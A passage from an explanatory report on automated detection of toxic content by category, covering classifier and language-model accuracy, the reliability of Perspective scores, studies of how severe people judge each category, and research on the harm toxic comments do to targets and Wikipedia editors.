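The experiments are better evidence. On the dataset of user requests, RoBERTa trained with ordinary binary cross-entropy had a mean average precision of 0.24, compared with 0.50 for the full method. The full method scored best in eight of nine combinations of dataset and underlying model, and in the ninth it scored 0.271 while a rival method scored 0.276. But each result comes from a single run, and the method used the fully labelled validation set to determine how common each category was and which ones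 occurred together.

Its lead over the language model GPT-4o, which scored 0.30 on the same requests, is less convincing. Mean average precision measures how well a model ranks items, but the researchers converted GPT-4o's answers into yes or no, which left most items tied. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

### Which mistakes affect which category?

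*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four language models on 20,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. For each label, the table shows recall, the share of comments with that label that the model found.

| Category | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
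| Threat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Obscene (profanity) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Identity attack | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found about nine in ten insults but fewer than half of the identity attacks. Qwen, the smallest model, found 88% of identity attacks. There are no figures for false alarms by category, so Qwen may be good at recognising identity attacks or may just flag most comments about groups.

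The labels may explain part of the low recall. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy, recall and F1 for the whole test are consistent only if about half of the comments counted as unsafe. Only about 8% of Civil Comments messages are toxic under the usual majority threshold. The researchers kept the collection's original mix, so they may have counted labels that only one or two raters chose. If so, some of the identity attacks that GPT-5.2 "missed" are comments that most raters didn't consider attacks either.

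#### Swearing taken for abuse

Classifiers often label text as hostile just because it contains a swear word. Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to its documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote.

Language models make the same mistake even when their instructions allow mild swearing. Zhang and colleagues told the models to call a text unsafe only if harsh language was explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. At least one model still flagged a complaint that a film was "a load of sh*te". On Civil Comments, the models found 83% to 94% of the texts that broke this rule, but their overall accuracy was only 57% to 63%, mostly because of false alarms.

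#### Identity words taken for attacks

In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got high toxicity scores because they named an identity. The training data is probably the cause. Comments that mention gay people are toxic more often than average in Civil Comments, so a classifier can improve its average result by treating the word "gay" as a warning sign. Jigsaw published the problem and later ran a public contest to reduce it, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as rare openness for a commercial provider.

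To measure this bias, Duchêne and colleagues compared harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that don't. A good classifier should give the toxic comment the higher score. Their least biased version of RoBERTa got roughly one pair in ten wrong. In the reverse comparison, between toxic comments that mention a group and harmless ones that don't, it got about one in 25 wrong. Their classifiers were therefore more likely to mistake a harmless mention of a group for an attack than to miss a toxic comment that mentioned one. Results were worst for comments mentioning Black, gay, Muslim or white people.

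Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective's identity-attack score on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five raters from the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the majority of raters was close to chance, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right more often than most of the systems.

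The comparison put the systems at a disadvantage in two ways. The raters assumed that the writer belonged to the group, which a program usually can't determine from the post alone. Chance and Chang also counted any "unsafe" verdict from some systems as judging the slur derogatory, although the system might have flagged the post for another reason. WildGuard, which is designed to check requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use. Anyone who used it to moderate a forum would block these writers' posts, whatever the reason for its verdicts.

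#### Politely worded hostility missed

A classifier that relies too heavily on offensive words will miss hostile comments that contain none. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." Two language models flagged it, but a third, OLMo-2-7B, did not. OLMo-2-7B rarely raised false alarms, but a low false-alarm rate can also mean that a model flags too little. Across the study's tests, two specialised moderation models also missed many harmful items: Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

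Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models to judge whether a writer expressed or encouraged harm. GPT-5.2 correctly judged 91% of Civil Comments messages but found only 33% of the harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 92% of the messages and found 25% of the harmful ones. At least one model failed to flag a comment that called Somali immigrants economically unsuccessful and prone to crime, and asked why Canada would want more of them. The comment contains no slur or threat, but it stereotypes everyone from one country.

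The correct answers in that test came from a formula based on scores by another language model, GPT-4.1. When the question was about intention, these answers matched the majority view of five human raters 84% of the time on a sample of 200 texts from four datasets. Some of the apparent misses may therefore reflect errors in the answer key, though probably not enough to explain recall as low as 25%.

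Perspective also missed some abusive language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. A word can therefore score low simply because it was rare in the training data.

### What did Perspective's scores mean?

Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026, gave researchers a separate score for each category, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that it was never fit for its central role in research. They first point out that Jigsaw's one-sentence descriptions didn't explain how the categories differed, how they related to overall toxicity or whether the list was complete. A high insult score with a low toxicity score might therefore be an error or a correct description of friendly teasing.

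The public documentation and the raters' instructions defined toxicity differently. Under the published definition, a comment must be rude or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. For raters, according to Hartmann and colleagues, either condition was enough. Raters following that rule would label a rude joke toxic even if nobody would leave over it, so a model that learned their labels perfectly would still not measure what users expected.

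The scores were also easy to misread as probabilities. Jigsaw adjusted them using a set of comments of which half were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.8 really did mean an 80% chance of toxicity in that set, or odds of four to one. On a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, the odds are

4 × (0.08 / 0.92) = 0.35,

which is a probability of about 26%. If only 1% of comments are toxic, it falls to about 4%. The same score can therefore mean very different things on two forums. Nor does it show how many people would find a comment toxic.

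According to Hartmann and colleagues, later research typically kept only the overall toxicity score and turned it into a yes-or-no answer with an arbitrary threshold, though they don't count how many studies did so. This discards the categories even when the research question depends on them. Some researchers used toxicity as a stand-in for hate speech or political incivility without acknowledging the difference. Studies that used the identity-attack score for hate speech usually did acknowledge that the two differ. In one test on tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave Perspective an F1 score above 0.33 against human ratings of incivility.

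Jigsaw also retrained the models without version numbers or a full record of changes. In 2023, Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of opening phrases for testing whether language models continue them in toxic ways. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in HELM, a set of language model tests. A model could therefore appear safer than an older one just because researchers had tested it later. They rescored for overall toxicity, so the effect on the separate categories is unknown.

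Researchers compounded Perspective's errors by using it both to filter language models' training text and to grade the finished models. If Perspective mistook harmless comments by gay writers for toxic ones and removed them from the training text, the same mistake could make a model that avoided such language look safer.

Perspective did poorly in realistic tests, but better than academic hate-speech classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that its failures are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much data and documentation. OpenAI discloses less about how it trained its moderation service, and the service can change while its name stays the same.

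### Do language models separate the categories better?

Developers can now write the definition of each category into a language model's instructions. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) does this for the Civil Comments categories and settles several questions that Perspective's short definitions left open. Under its instructions, criticism of a policy isn't an insult unless it belittles someone, calling for violence counts as a threat, political affiliation isn't a protected identity, and a comment can be both toxic and an insult. But the instructions put sexually explicit wording under "obscene", so that label again mixes sexual content with swearing.

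Models can misapply even a clear definition. Zhang and colleagues had models judge each text separately by the harshness of its wording and by the writer's intention. When the correct answers differed, as they do for friendly swearing, GPT-5.2 got both right for 74% of Civil Comments messages and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 72%, so both models can distinguish the two questions. When the correct answers were the same, GPT-5.2 got both right for only 46% and Gemini for 39%, apparently because they labeled too much mild wording as harsh.

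Extra instructions had mixed effects on how well models classified reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which improved the results of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. Telling ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. But its scores fell by an average of 0.06 for derogatory posts, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones, which increased the risk of missing real attacks.

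Separate results for hate speech and sexual content suggest that hate speech is usually harder to detect. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested systems that check requests to chatbots. The table shows the share of harmful requests each system detected.

| System | Hate speech | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict setting) | 85% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 83% | 99% |
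| Nemotron Safety Guard | 83% | 99% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 76% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 80% |

Six of the seven systems detected sexual content more often than hate speech. Small differences between systems mean little, because Qwen3Guard's 85% detection rate has a margin of error from 77% to 91%. A system that flagged everything would also detect 100%, so a buyer needs to know the false-alarm rate.

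*Bielik Guard* (2026) reports F1, which penalises false alarms, for two small classifiers of Polish text. They scored 0.89 and 0.92 for sexual content, about 0.75 for vulgar language, and 0.63 and 0.67 for hate. The paper attributes the low hate scores to the subjectivity of hate speech labels. If raters disagree about which comments are hateful, no classifier can match all their answers.

Sorting comments into more categories is harder still. In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (2026), language models sorted programmers' comments into eleven kinds of toxicity. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored a macro-F1 of only 0.42. The models recognised profanity well but often mistook hostile remarks about an object, such as a piece of code, for insults, profanity, trolling or harmless comments. Newer models may do better, but a developer who wants to treat attacks on code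 differently from attacks on people should test that distinction separately.

One advantage of specialised models in *Safety-Flag* is that their confidence better indicates whether they are right. On tests that didn't overlap with the specialised models' known training data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.13 for specialised models and 0.205 for general-purpose ones. A model that is 90% sure of its answers but right only 70% of the time has a gap of 0.2. If a moderator sends only uncertain cases for human review, a large gap means that many confident mistakes will go unreviewed.

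Much recent research still tests only whether a comment is toxic. *Anti-AI in the Wild* chose GPT-5.4-mini as its detector after comparing it with others on 766 posts, of which 14.6% were toxic. The paper relied on F1 and kappa because a program that labelled every post harmless would have been 85.4% accurate.

In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on posts about romance games aimed mainly at women. Their best language-model detector reached an F1 of 0.82 on the Chinese site Weibo and 0.78 on Reddit, well ahead of Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. This is good evidence for using language models to find toxic posts in a community with its own slang. The results don't show how well the models would tell a threat from an insult, because the researchers recorded each toxic post's target but not its category.

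## Which categories do people judge most severe?

A promise to slap someone and a promise to kill them are both labeled "threat", so a category label is a poor guide to how severe people think a message is. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, participants rated each comment from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic" before ticking their reasons. These ratings can be used to compare the categories by severity, but they support two different rankings.

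### Two rankings from one survey

Kumar and colleagues used the median of the five ratings as a comment's overall rating. The table shows the share of comments at each overall rating that had each label. The survey asked about sexual harassment, not sexually explicit material.

| Comment's rating | Insult | Profanity | Identity attack | Threat | Sexual harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely toxic | 89% | 78% | 85% | 59% | 39% |
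| Very toxic | 89% | 74% | 79% | 54% | 34% |
| Moderately toxic | 85% | 69% | 70% | 44% | 27% |
| Slightly toxic | 76% | 59% | 57% | 30% | 18% |
| Overall | 67% | 52% | 51% | 31% | 18% |

Kumar and colleagues found that 3.3% of threats were extremely toxic, compared with 2.9% of identity attacks. Identity attacks still appeared in more of the extremely toxic comments (85%, compared with 59% for threats) because they were more common overall.

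Both results are correct, because the two percentages have different denominators. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(extreme given category) = P(extreme) × P(category given extreme) / P(category).

P(extreme) is the same for every category, so the categories' order depends only on each one's share of extreme comments divided by its overall share. The last column shows how high each figure could go if every extremely toxic comment had that label.

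| Category | Share of extreme comments / overall share | Part of the category rated extremely toxic | Highest possible figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 39 / 18 = 2.17 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Threat | 59 / 31 = 1.90 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Identity attack | 85 / 51 = 1.67 | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Profanity | 78 / 52 = 1.50 | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Insult | 89 / 67 = 1.33 | 2.3% | 2.6% |

In 10,000 comments with this mix, about 173 would be extremely toxic. These would include 147 of the 5,100 identity attacks (2.9%) and 102 of the 3,100 threats (3.3%). A threat is therefore slightly more likely than an identity attack to be extremely toxic.

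If all the figures describe the same set of comments, the two orders have to match, so the match is a check on the arithmetic and adds no evidence about severity. Dividing each percentage in the third column by its ratio gives about 1.7%, which confirms that the five categories share one denominator. Yet Kumar and colleagues report that only 1% of all their comments were extremely toxic.

The percentages are probably based only on comments that at least one person found toxic. All five people rated about 15% of comments "not at all toxic". If 1.47% of all comments were extremely toxic, which rounds to 1%, leaving out that 15% would raise the share to 1.73%, which rounds to 2%. The total must still include comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", because insults make up 67% overall but at least 76% at every toxic level. If the total is the comments that at least one person found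 toxic, insults make up 67% of those and about 57% of all comments.

### Why the rarer categories come out on top

A very common category can't rank high on the second measure. Even if every extremely toxic comment were an insult, only 2.6% of insults would be extremely toxic, which is below the figure for identity attacks. Insults come last partly because participants found them in so many mild comments.

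The way Kumar and colleagues pooled the answers also favours rare categories. A comment apparently received a label if just one person ticked that category, and more people saw the list of categories for an extremely toxic comment than for a mild one. Each additional person who saw the list made more labels likely, whatever the comment contained.

Suppose twice as many people saw the list for an extremely toxic comment as for a typical one, and each was no more likely than usual to tick any box. A category with an overall share of s would then have a share of 1 − (1 − s)² among extremely toxic comments.

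| Category | Predicted share of extremely toxic comments | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 89% | 89% |
| Profanity | 77% | 78% |
| Identity attack | 76% | 85% |
| Threat | 52% | 59% |
| Sexual harassment | 33% | 39% |

These predictions assume that no category is more severe than another, yet they produce the same order as the second ranking, with sexual harassment first and insults last. The order alone is therefore poor evidence that people judge threats more severely than identity attacks. However, identity attacks, threats and sexual harassment are all more common among the extremely toxic comments than the model predicts, while insults and profanity are not. This suggests that people judge those three categories more severely than insults and profanity. The model can't rank the three, because the doubling is a guess and real answers aren't independent.

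The survey also left out most of the egregious comments that existing classifiers could detect, because Kumar and colleagues expected little disagreement about them. Including detailed death threats might have changed the results considerably.

### Separating a threat from the slur beside it

Overlap between categories is a further problem, because participants rated whole comments. If a comment contains both a threat and an ethnic slur, its rating counts towards both categories, even if the slur alone made people choose "extremely toxic". Of the extremely toxic comments, 85% were identity attacks and 59% were threats, so at least 44% were both, which is about three quarters of the extremely toxic threats.

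Overlap between categories can reverse a severity ranking. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, a threat adds 1 point to a comment's severity and an identity attack adds 2. If a collection has 100 threats and 400 identity attacks, including 80 comments that are both, the threats average 2.6 points and the identity attacks 2.2. Threats rank higher, although an identity attack adds twice as much, because 80% of the threats are also identity attacks, while only 20% of the identity attacks are also threats.

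A regression can separate the contributions:

S = b₀ + Σ bⱼCⱼ + Σ gⱼₖCⱼCₖ + e.

S is the severity rating, and Cⱼ is 1 if the comment belongs to category j and 0 otherwise. Each bⱼ estimates how much category j adds to the rating by itself. The second sum covers the ten possible pairs of categories, and gⱼₖ estimates how much more or less severe a pair is than its two categories' separate effects added together. The last term, e, covers everything else. In the invented example, the regression would recover 1 point for threats and 2 points for identity attacks, with nothing extra for the pair.

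The regressions that Kumar and colleagues published examine which participants find comments toxic, not how much each category adds to a comment's toxicity rating. The individual answers are public, but they are awkward to use for estimating this because they leave out the mildest reactions to threats. The same person also supplied the rating and the reasons for it, and someone very angry about a comment may tick more boxes. A better design would have one group of people label the comments and another rate their severity.

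Even then, threatening comments may differ from other comments in ways that no label records. A safer method is to write several versions of one message and randomly assign people to read one of them:

| | No identity attack | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | "Move your car." | "Move your car. You Belgians can't park." |
| Threat | "Move your car or I'll slap you." | "Move your car or I'll slap you. You Belgians can't park." |

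If the polite request scored 0.2, the request with the identity attack 1.4, the threat 1.6 and the threat with the identity attack 3.3, the identity attack would add 1.2 points to the request and 1.7 to the threat. Together, the threat and the identity attack would raise the score by half a point more than the sum of their separate effects. The researcher would need to test many different messages, or the results might apply only to quarrels about parking. A fifth version with "You can't park" would show how much of the effect comes from the insult and how much from the nationality.

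*Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised experiments with 5,130 Americans in one study and 3,734 in another. The experiments varied whether a post was uncivil, intolerant or violently threatening, and whom it attacked. Participants then chose what, if anything, the platform should do. The paper's supplement lists separate studies of posts about LGBTQ people, billionaires and Christians.

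Only violent threats against minority groups led a majority to want the post removed or the account suspended, and that majority was narrow. Few people wanted any action against uncivil or intolerant posts, whoever the target was. The experiments provide better evidence than the survey does that people take threats more seriously than identity attacks. Identity attacks correspond only roughly to intolerance, because Pradel and colleagues' definition of intolerance includes inciting violence. Their "incivility" also combines insults with swearing, so the experiments don't show whether people judge insults or swearing more severe.

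People can find a post severe without wanting it removed, and some defend a writer's right to post things that appal them. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 30% of participants would not have removed any of the comments they read, but a tenth of those people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

Experiments can also change a message's author without changing its text. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) cites work by Wuestenenk and colleagues in which people judged identical content more harshly when it came from a political opponent. Categories based on the text alone cannot explain that difference.

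### What would you fine the writer?

It is hard to show on a five-point scale that one thing is far worse than another, so Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate severity by naming sums of money. For *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, they surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 types of harmful content, from clickbait to the sale of human organs. Each person considered a random half of the list.

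Each type came with a short scenario, such as a Facebook post calling the people of a certain country insects. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content. They also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

Some of the sums were absurdly large, including a fine of $10¹⁷, so Jiang and colleagues capped the top 5% of answers. They then rescaled each person's answers to a range of 0 to 550,000, which made different currencies comparable. Finally, they averaged the fine and the removal spending to get a severity score.

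When the types are ordered from mildest to most severe, the scores in every country roughly follow an exponential curve, y = Ae^(kx), where x is the type's rank, counting from the mildest. The growth rate k ranged from 0.015 in India to 0.031 in Vietnam, so severity rose by about 1.5% to 3.1% with each rank. In the United States, images of child exploitation scored almost 15 times as high as clickbait, but less than twice as high on the five-point scale.

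The "15 times" compares rescaled scores, not the fines themselves. The rescaling turned each person's lowest answer into 0 and the highest into 550,000, so someone who would fine one writer $500 and another $1,000 would get scores of 0 and 550,000, although the second fine is only twice the first. The exponential curve is also only approximate. For the United States, it implies that the top of the list scores about 6.6 times as high as the bottom, less than half the actual ratio.

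The shape of the curve also depends on which categories are on the list. If the researchers had divided clickbait into ten types, the curve would have had a longer flat stretch at the start. Still, the difference in severity between first and second place can be much larger than the difference between 40th and 41st, which matters to anyone who sets priorities with a numbered list.

The rankings differed between countries but were still similar, with correlations between pairs of countries ranging from 0.63 to 0.89. Participants in every country ranked harm to children and other vulnerable groups high and clickbait at or near the bottom. They disagreed most about the middle of the list, where much ordinary toxic content probably belongs. The table shows the closest matches to the five categories in the published comparisons.

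| Category | Closest type or topic | How its place varied |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | None | Unknown |
| Insult | Harassment | Relatively high in Turkey, relatively low in Egypt |
| Threat | Violence, a topic that includes gory images | Median place between 23rd (United States) and 46th (Philippines) |
| Identity attack | Hate speech that excludes or dehumanises a group | Exclusion relatively high in Brazil and the United States; dehumanisation relatively high in Vietnam and Indonesia |
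| Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit language | Relatively high in Egypt; 43 places between the highest and lowest national ranking |

"Relatively high" compares a category's rank across countries, so harassment could be relatively high in Turkey and still rank below hate speech there. The table is most informative about sexually explicit language, which participants in at least one country placed among the 23 most severe types and participants in another placed 44th or lower. For harassment and hate speech, the gap between countries was always less than 33 places. A single global severity score would therefore be hardest to defend for sexually explicit language.

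The University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023) describes a study in which people outside the United States judged insults more harmful than Americans did, especially when the insults damaged a family's reputation. People in every country studied judged sharing someone's sexual photos without consent to be the most harmful. Such a post could have a polite caption and so not be labeled as an insult, a threat or profanity.

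### What makes one message worse than another?

Surveys show which content people consider severe, but not why. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 experts, most of whom worked on content moderation and policy, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each person sorted 20 cards, with headings such as "Hate Speech" and "Violence", from most to least severe and explained the order. The researchers were interested in the reasons and didn't publish the average rankings.

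The explanations involved four types of harm. Physical harm is injury to the body, including self-injury and death. Emotional harm ranges from annoyance to trauma. Relational harm is damage to a person's reputation or relationships, and financial harm is the loss of money or property, including online accounts. One message can cause several types of harm. If someone publishes a woman's private photos, she may be distressed, lose friends and lose her job.

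Most participants thought physical harm could be the most severe kind, which helps explain why people take threats seriously. But a threat that nobody carries out causes fear rather than injury, and one moderation expert warned that people greatly underestimate emotional harm.

Scheuerman and colleagues identified eight factors that affect severity, and also discussed a ninth, the medium:

| Factor | What participants tended to judge more severe |
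|---|---|
| Perspective | Harm to the target, compared with harm to people who only see the content |
| Intent | Deliberate harm, although intent mattered less when the result was grave |
| Agency | Harm that the person had no choice about |
| Experience | Harm that the person judging it knew from their own life |
| Scale | Harm to many people, or by many attackers against one person |
| Urgency | Harm that someone has to stop quickly |
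| Vulnerability | Harm to children, animals or marginalised groups |
| Sphere | No agreement on whether public or private harm is worse |
| Medium | Images and video, especially live video, compared with text |

Participants didn't treat illegality as a reason to call content severe, and even the legal scholar among them thought laws varied too much between cultures to be a guide.

These factors can change which of two categories people judge more severe. Some participants considered hate speech worse than bullying because it affects a whole vulnerable group, while bullying affects one person. Others pointed out that bullying becomes very severe when a crowd does it. One insult from a stranger may be less severe than an identity attack, but 500 mild insults in an afternoon may be worse. The factors can also reinforce one another, as when a crowd attacks a child. *Online Harassment in Majority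 Contexts* (2023) adds that insults and rumours do disproportionate harm to people with fewer resources to cope.

Agency separates an unwanted demand for pictures from explicit messages between willing adults, but its role was less clear for self-harm. Ordinary users tended to rate content promoting self-injury and eating disorders as less severe than industry experts did, and some participants reasoned that viewers could decide whether to act on it. Goyal and colleagues count encouraging self-harm as a threat in their labelling instructions. A severity score for threats labelled this way would combine promises of violence, which most people take very seriously, with messages whose severity experts and the public may disagree about.

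The framework has limits. Most of the experts worked for two companies, Facebook paid for part of the research, and the participants came only from North America, Western Europe and South Asia. Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak (2024), in *Harmful YouTube Video Detection*, also object that the framework's types of harm are based on what users perceive rather than what can be observed in the content. They prefer categories that a rater can check, and group insults, obscenities and hate speech under "hate and harassment".

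Their objection is a good reason not to label comments "emotional harm" or "relational harm". It is a weaker objection to using the framework to study severity, which is a matter of perception anyway. But it does point to a problem for raters, who can rarely tell from the text how many other people are attacking the same target, whether the target is a child, or what happened before. If two raters score the severity of "See you outside school tomorrow", one may imagine a friend and the other a stalker, and their scores will differ even if they agree about how severe stalking is.

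## What is known about the harm each kind of content causes?

A target may be unmoved by a comment that most people judge severe, or leave a website because of one that outsiders find mild. Researchers therefore study the effects of toxic content as well as its perceived severity. They have looked at distress to the target, withdrawal from a discussion, effects on bystanders, and violence or loss offline. Few of their studies separate the five categories.

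| Outcome | Main designs | Categories studied |
|---|---|---|
| Distress to the target | Surveys of people's experiences | Threats, hate speech and insulting messages, but not profanity |
| Withdrawal | Surveys; records of activity before and after a toxic comment | Toxic comments or harassment as a whole |
| Effects on bystanders | Experiments that hide toxic posts from some users | Toxic posts as a whole, plus one comparison of an identity attack with a profane insult |
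| Violence offline | Comparisons of places and periods with more or less online hate | Hate speech only |

### Distress to the target

Researchers can't ethically send threats to randomly chosen people, so the evidence on how abuse affects its targets comes mainly from surveys. In *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms*, Hakami, Shafin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 230 students at a US institution that serves many minority students about six types of abuse: threats, hate speech, abusive messages, harassment, blackmail and doxxing. Threats match one of the five categories in this report, hate speech roughly matches identity attacks, and abusive messages roughly match insults.

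About half of the women and half of the men had experienced some abuse, but the types differed. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of abuse | Women (47) | Men (174) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 12 (26%) | 24 (14%) |
| Threats | 2 (4%) | 29 (17%) |
| Doxxing | 2 (4%) | 31 (18%) |
| Blackmail | 1 (2%) | 19 (11%) |

Students also rated the impact of the worst instance of each type of abuse they had experienced, from 1 (no effect) to 5 (irreparable and still felt). Women's average was 2.39 and men's 1.83, a statistically significant difference. This may partly reflect differences in the types of abuse women and men had experienced, and only about 23 women reported any abuse. The average was 1.58 for white students and 2.57 for Black students.

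The survey gives little basis for ranking the types by impact. No respondent rated a threat, blackmail or harassment at 5, which seems to suggest that hate speech and insults can do more lasting damage than threats. But when Hakami and colleagues interviewed 15 of the respondents, two described threats with an impact of 5. One woman stayed with a friend for several days after a former friend said that her boyfriend, supposedly a gang member, would come and shoot at the woman's house. The other woman withdrew from people, saw a therapist and a psychiatrist, and took medication. The survey and the interviews are hard to reconcile unless the women rated their experiences differently on the two occasions.

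Asking about the worst instance also makes common types of abuse look more harmful. If each insult has a 10% chance of affecting someone badly, a person who receives ten has a 65% chance of reporting a high impact (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Another problem is that the definition of abusive messages covers only those that "cause hurt or anger", so students who shrugged off an insult may not have reported it.

A larger UK survey covers more types of harm but provides less information about their impact. Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, asked 1,992 adults in June 2023 about 15 online harms. The table shows the harms closest to the five categories, along with cyberflashing (sending someone unrequested sexual pictures).

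| Harm | Saw it in the past year (women / men) | Feared receiving it (women / men) | Who reported being targeted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling | 62% / 63% | 47% / 29% | Men |
| Hate speech | 57% / 62% | 42% / 25% | Men |
| Misogyny | 53% / 48% | 49% / 14% | Women |
| Bullying | 43% / 38% | 51% / 31% | No clear difference |
| Threats of physical violence | 27% / 35% | 50% / 32% | Men |
| Threats of sexual violence | 17% / 18% | 53% / 26% | No clear difference |
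| Cyberflashing | 9% / 9% | 44% / 21% | Women |

Ranking harms by exposure gives a different order from ranking them by fear. Of the harms in the table, women had seen trolling most often, but more of them feared threats of sexual violence, which only 17% had seen. Fear doesn't measure harm done, however. When Stevens and colleagues asked where people's fears came from, 65% of women and 60% of men named the media, while only about 30% of each named their own experience.

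Stevens and colleagues describe women as 489% more likely than men to fear receiving misogyny, but this figure compares odds. The share of women who fear it (49%) is about 3.5 times the share of men (14%). *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms* (Enock, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier report that gives slightly different percentages, but it uses the same survey, so it doesn't independently confirm these results.

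The survey covered psychological impact, but only for online experiences in general. Of respondents, 48% had felt sad or low because of something online, 68% had felt angry or frustrated, and 11% had had physical symptoms such as insomnia or headaches. Women reported all three more often, although men reported more physical threats, hate speech and trolling aimed at them. Women may experience worse harms, or the same harm may affect them more. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't record which harm caused which feeling.

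There is especially little evidence on the harm that unwanted sexual content causes. The UK figures show that women were targets of cyberflashing more often than men and feared it more, but they don't measure how much distress it caused. They also cover pictures, while the sexually explicit category covers text. One man interviewed by Hakami and colleagues rated his experience of receiving unwanted sexual images at 3, but the sender was also threatening and blackmailing him. Neither survey separates the effect of an unwanted explicit comment from that of an accompanying threat or insult.

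### Withdrawal from the discussion

The Wikimedia survey in which 54% of harassed users reported participating less ran for two weeks in November 2015. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate existing research on in-product communication and/or survey*, users chose whether to answer it, and 38% of the 3,845 who did were sure that someone had harassed them. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, which would make harassment look more common than it was. The survey would also have missed most people who had already left Wikipedia for good, so the 54% could be too low as well as too high.

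The 54% covers all types of harassment combined. The survey also asked how often each type had occurred, but its breakdown looks wrong. Two readers questioned the results in the comments on *Harassment survey 2015; Luis Villa to leave WMF; knowledge engine background* (2016), an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. One pointed out that the results implied 891 victims of revenge porn (3,845 × 0.38 × 0.61). The other argued that the analysis had counted people who entered "0". For the first two days, the form had required a number for every type.

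That reader supported the argument with a mathematical limit. If every answer is between 1 and 100 and the average is m, the variance can't exceed (100 − m)(m − 1). With an average of 2, for example, the standard deviation can't be above 9.9. According to the reader, the published figures for revenge porn and hacking exceeded this limit, so some answers must have been below 1. The comment isn't an official correction, but the survey's figures for separate types of harassment aren't safe to use.

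Editing records avoid the problem of who chooses to answer a survey. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, examined 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. They counted the days on which an editor made at least one edit in the 100 days before and after a toxic comment. They then compared the change with that of equally active editors who had received a harmless comment:

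Δ = (after toxic − before toxic) − (after harmless − before harmless).

On English Wikipedia, a toxic comment was associated with an estimated loss of 1.2 active days per editor, relative to a comparison group. This would be the loss if, for example, editors went from 10 active days before the comment to 8 after it, while the comparison group went from 10 to 9.2. Estimates for the other languages ranged from 0.3 days in Italian to 1.9 in French. Smirnov and colleagues put the total loss for English Wikipedia at 265 "human-years", but a single edit is enough to make a day active, so this isn't 265 years of full-time work.

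Editors were also more likely to leave Wikipedia after a toxic comment, regardless of how many edits they had made. The risk of leaving is highest for newcomers, because 47% of English-language editors leave after their first edit anyway, compared with 0.7% of those who reach their hundredth.

These results fit the idea that toxic comments drive people away, but they don't prove it. A quarrel over an article may both provoke a toxic comment and make an editor tired of Wikipedia. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that matching editors by their earlier activity doesn't rule out this possibility.

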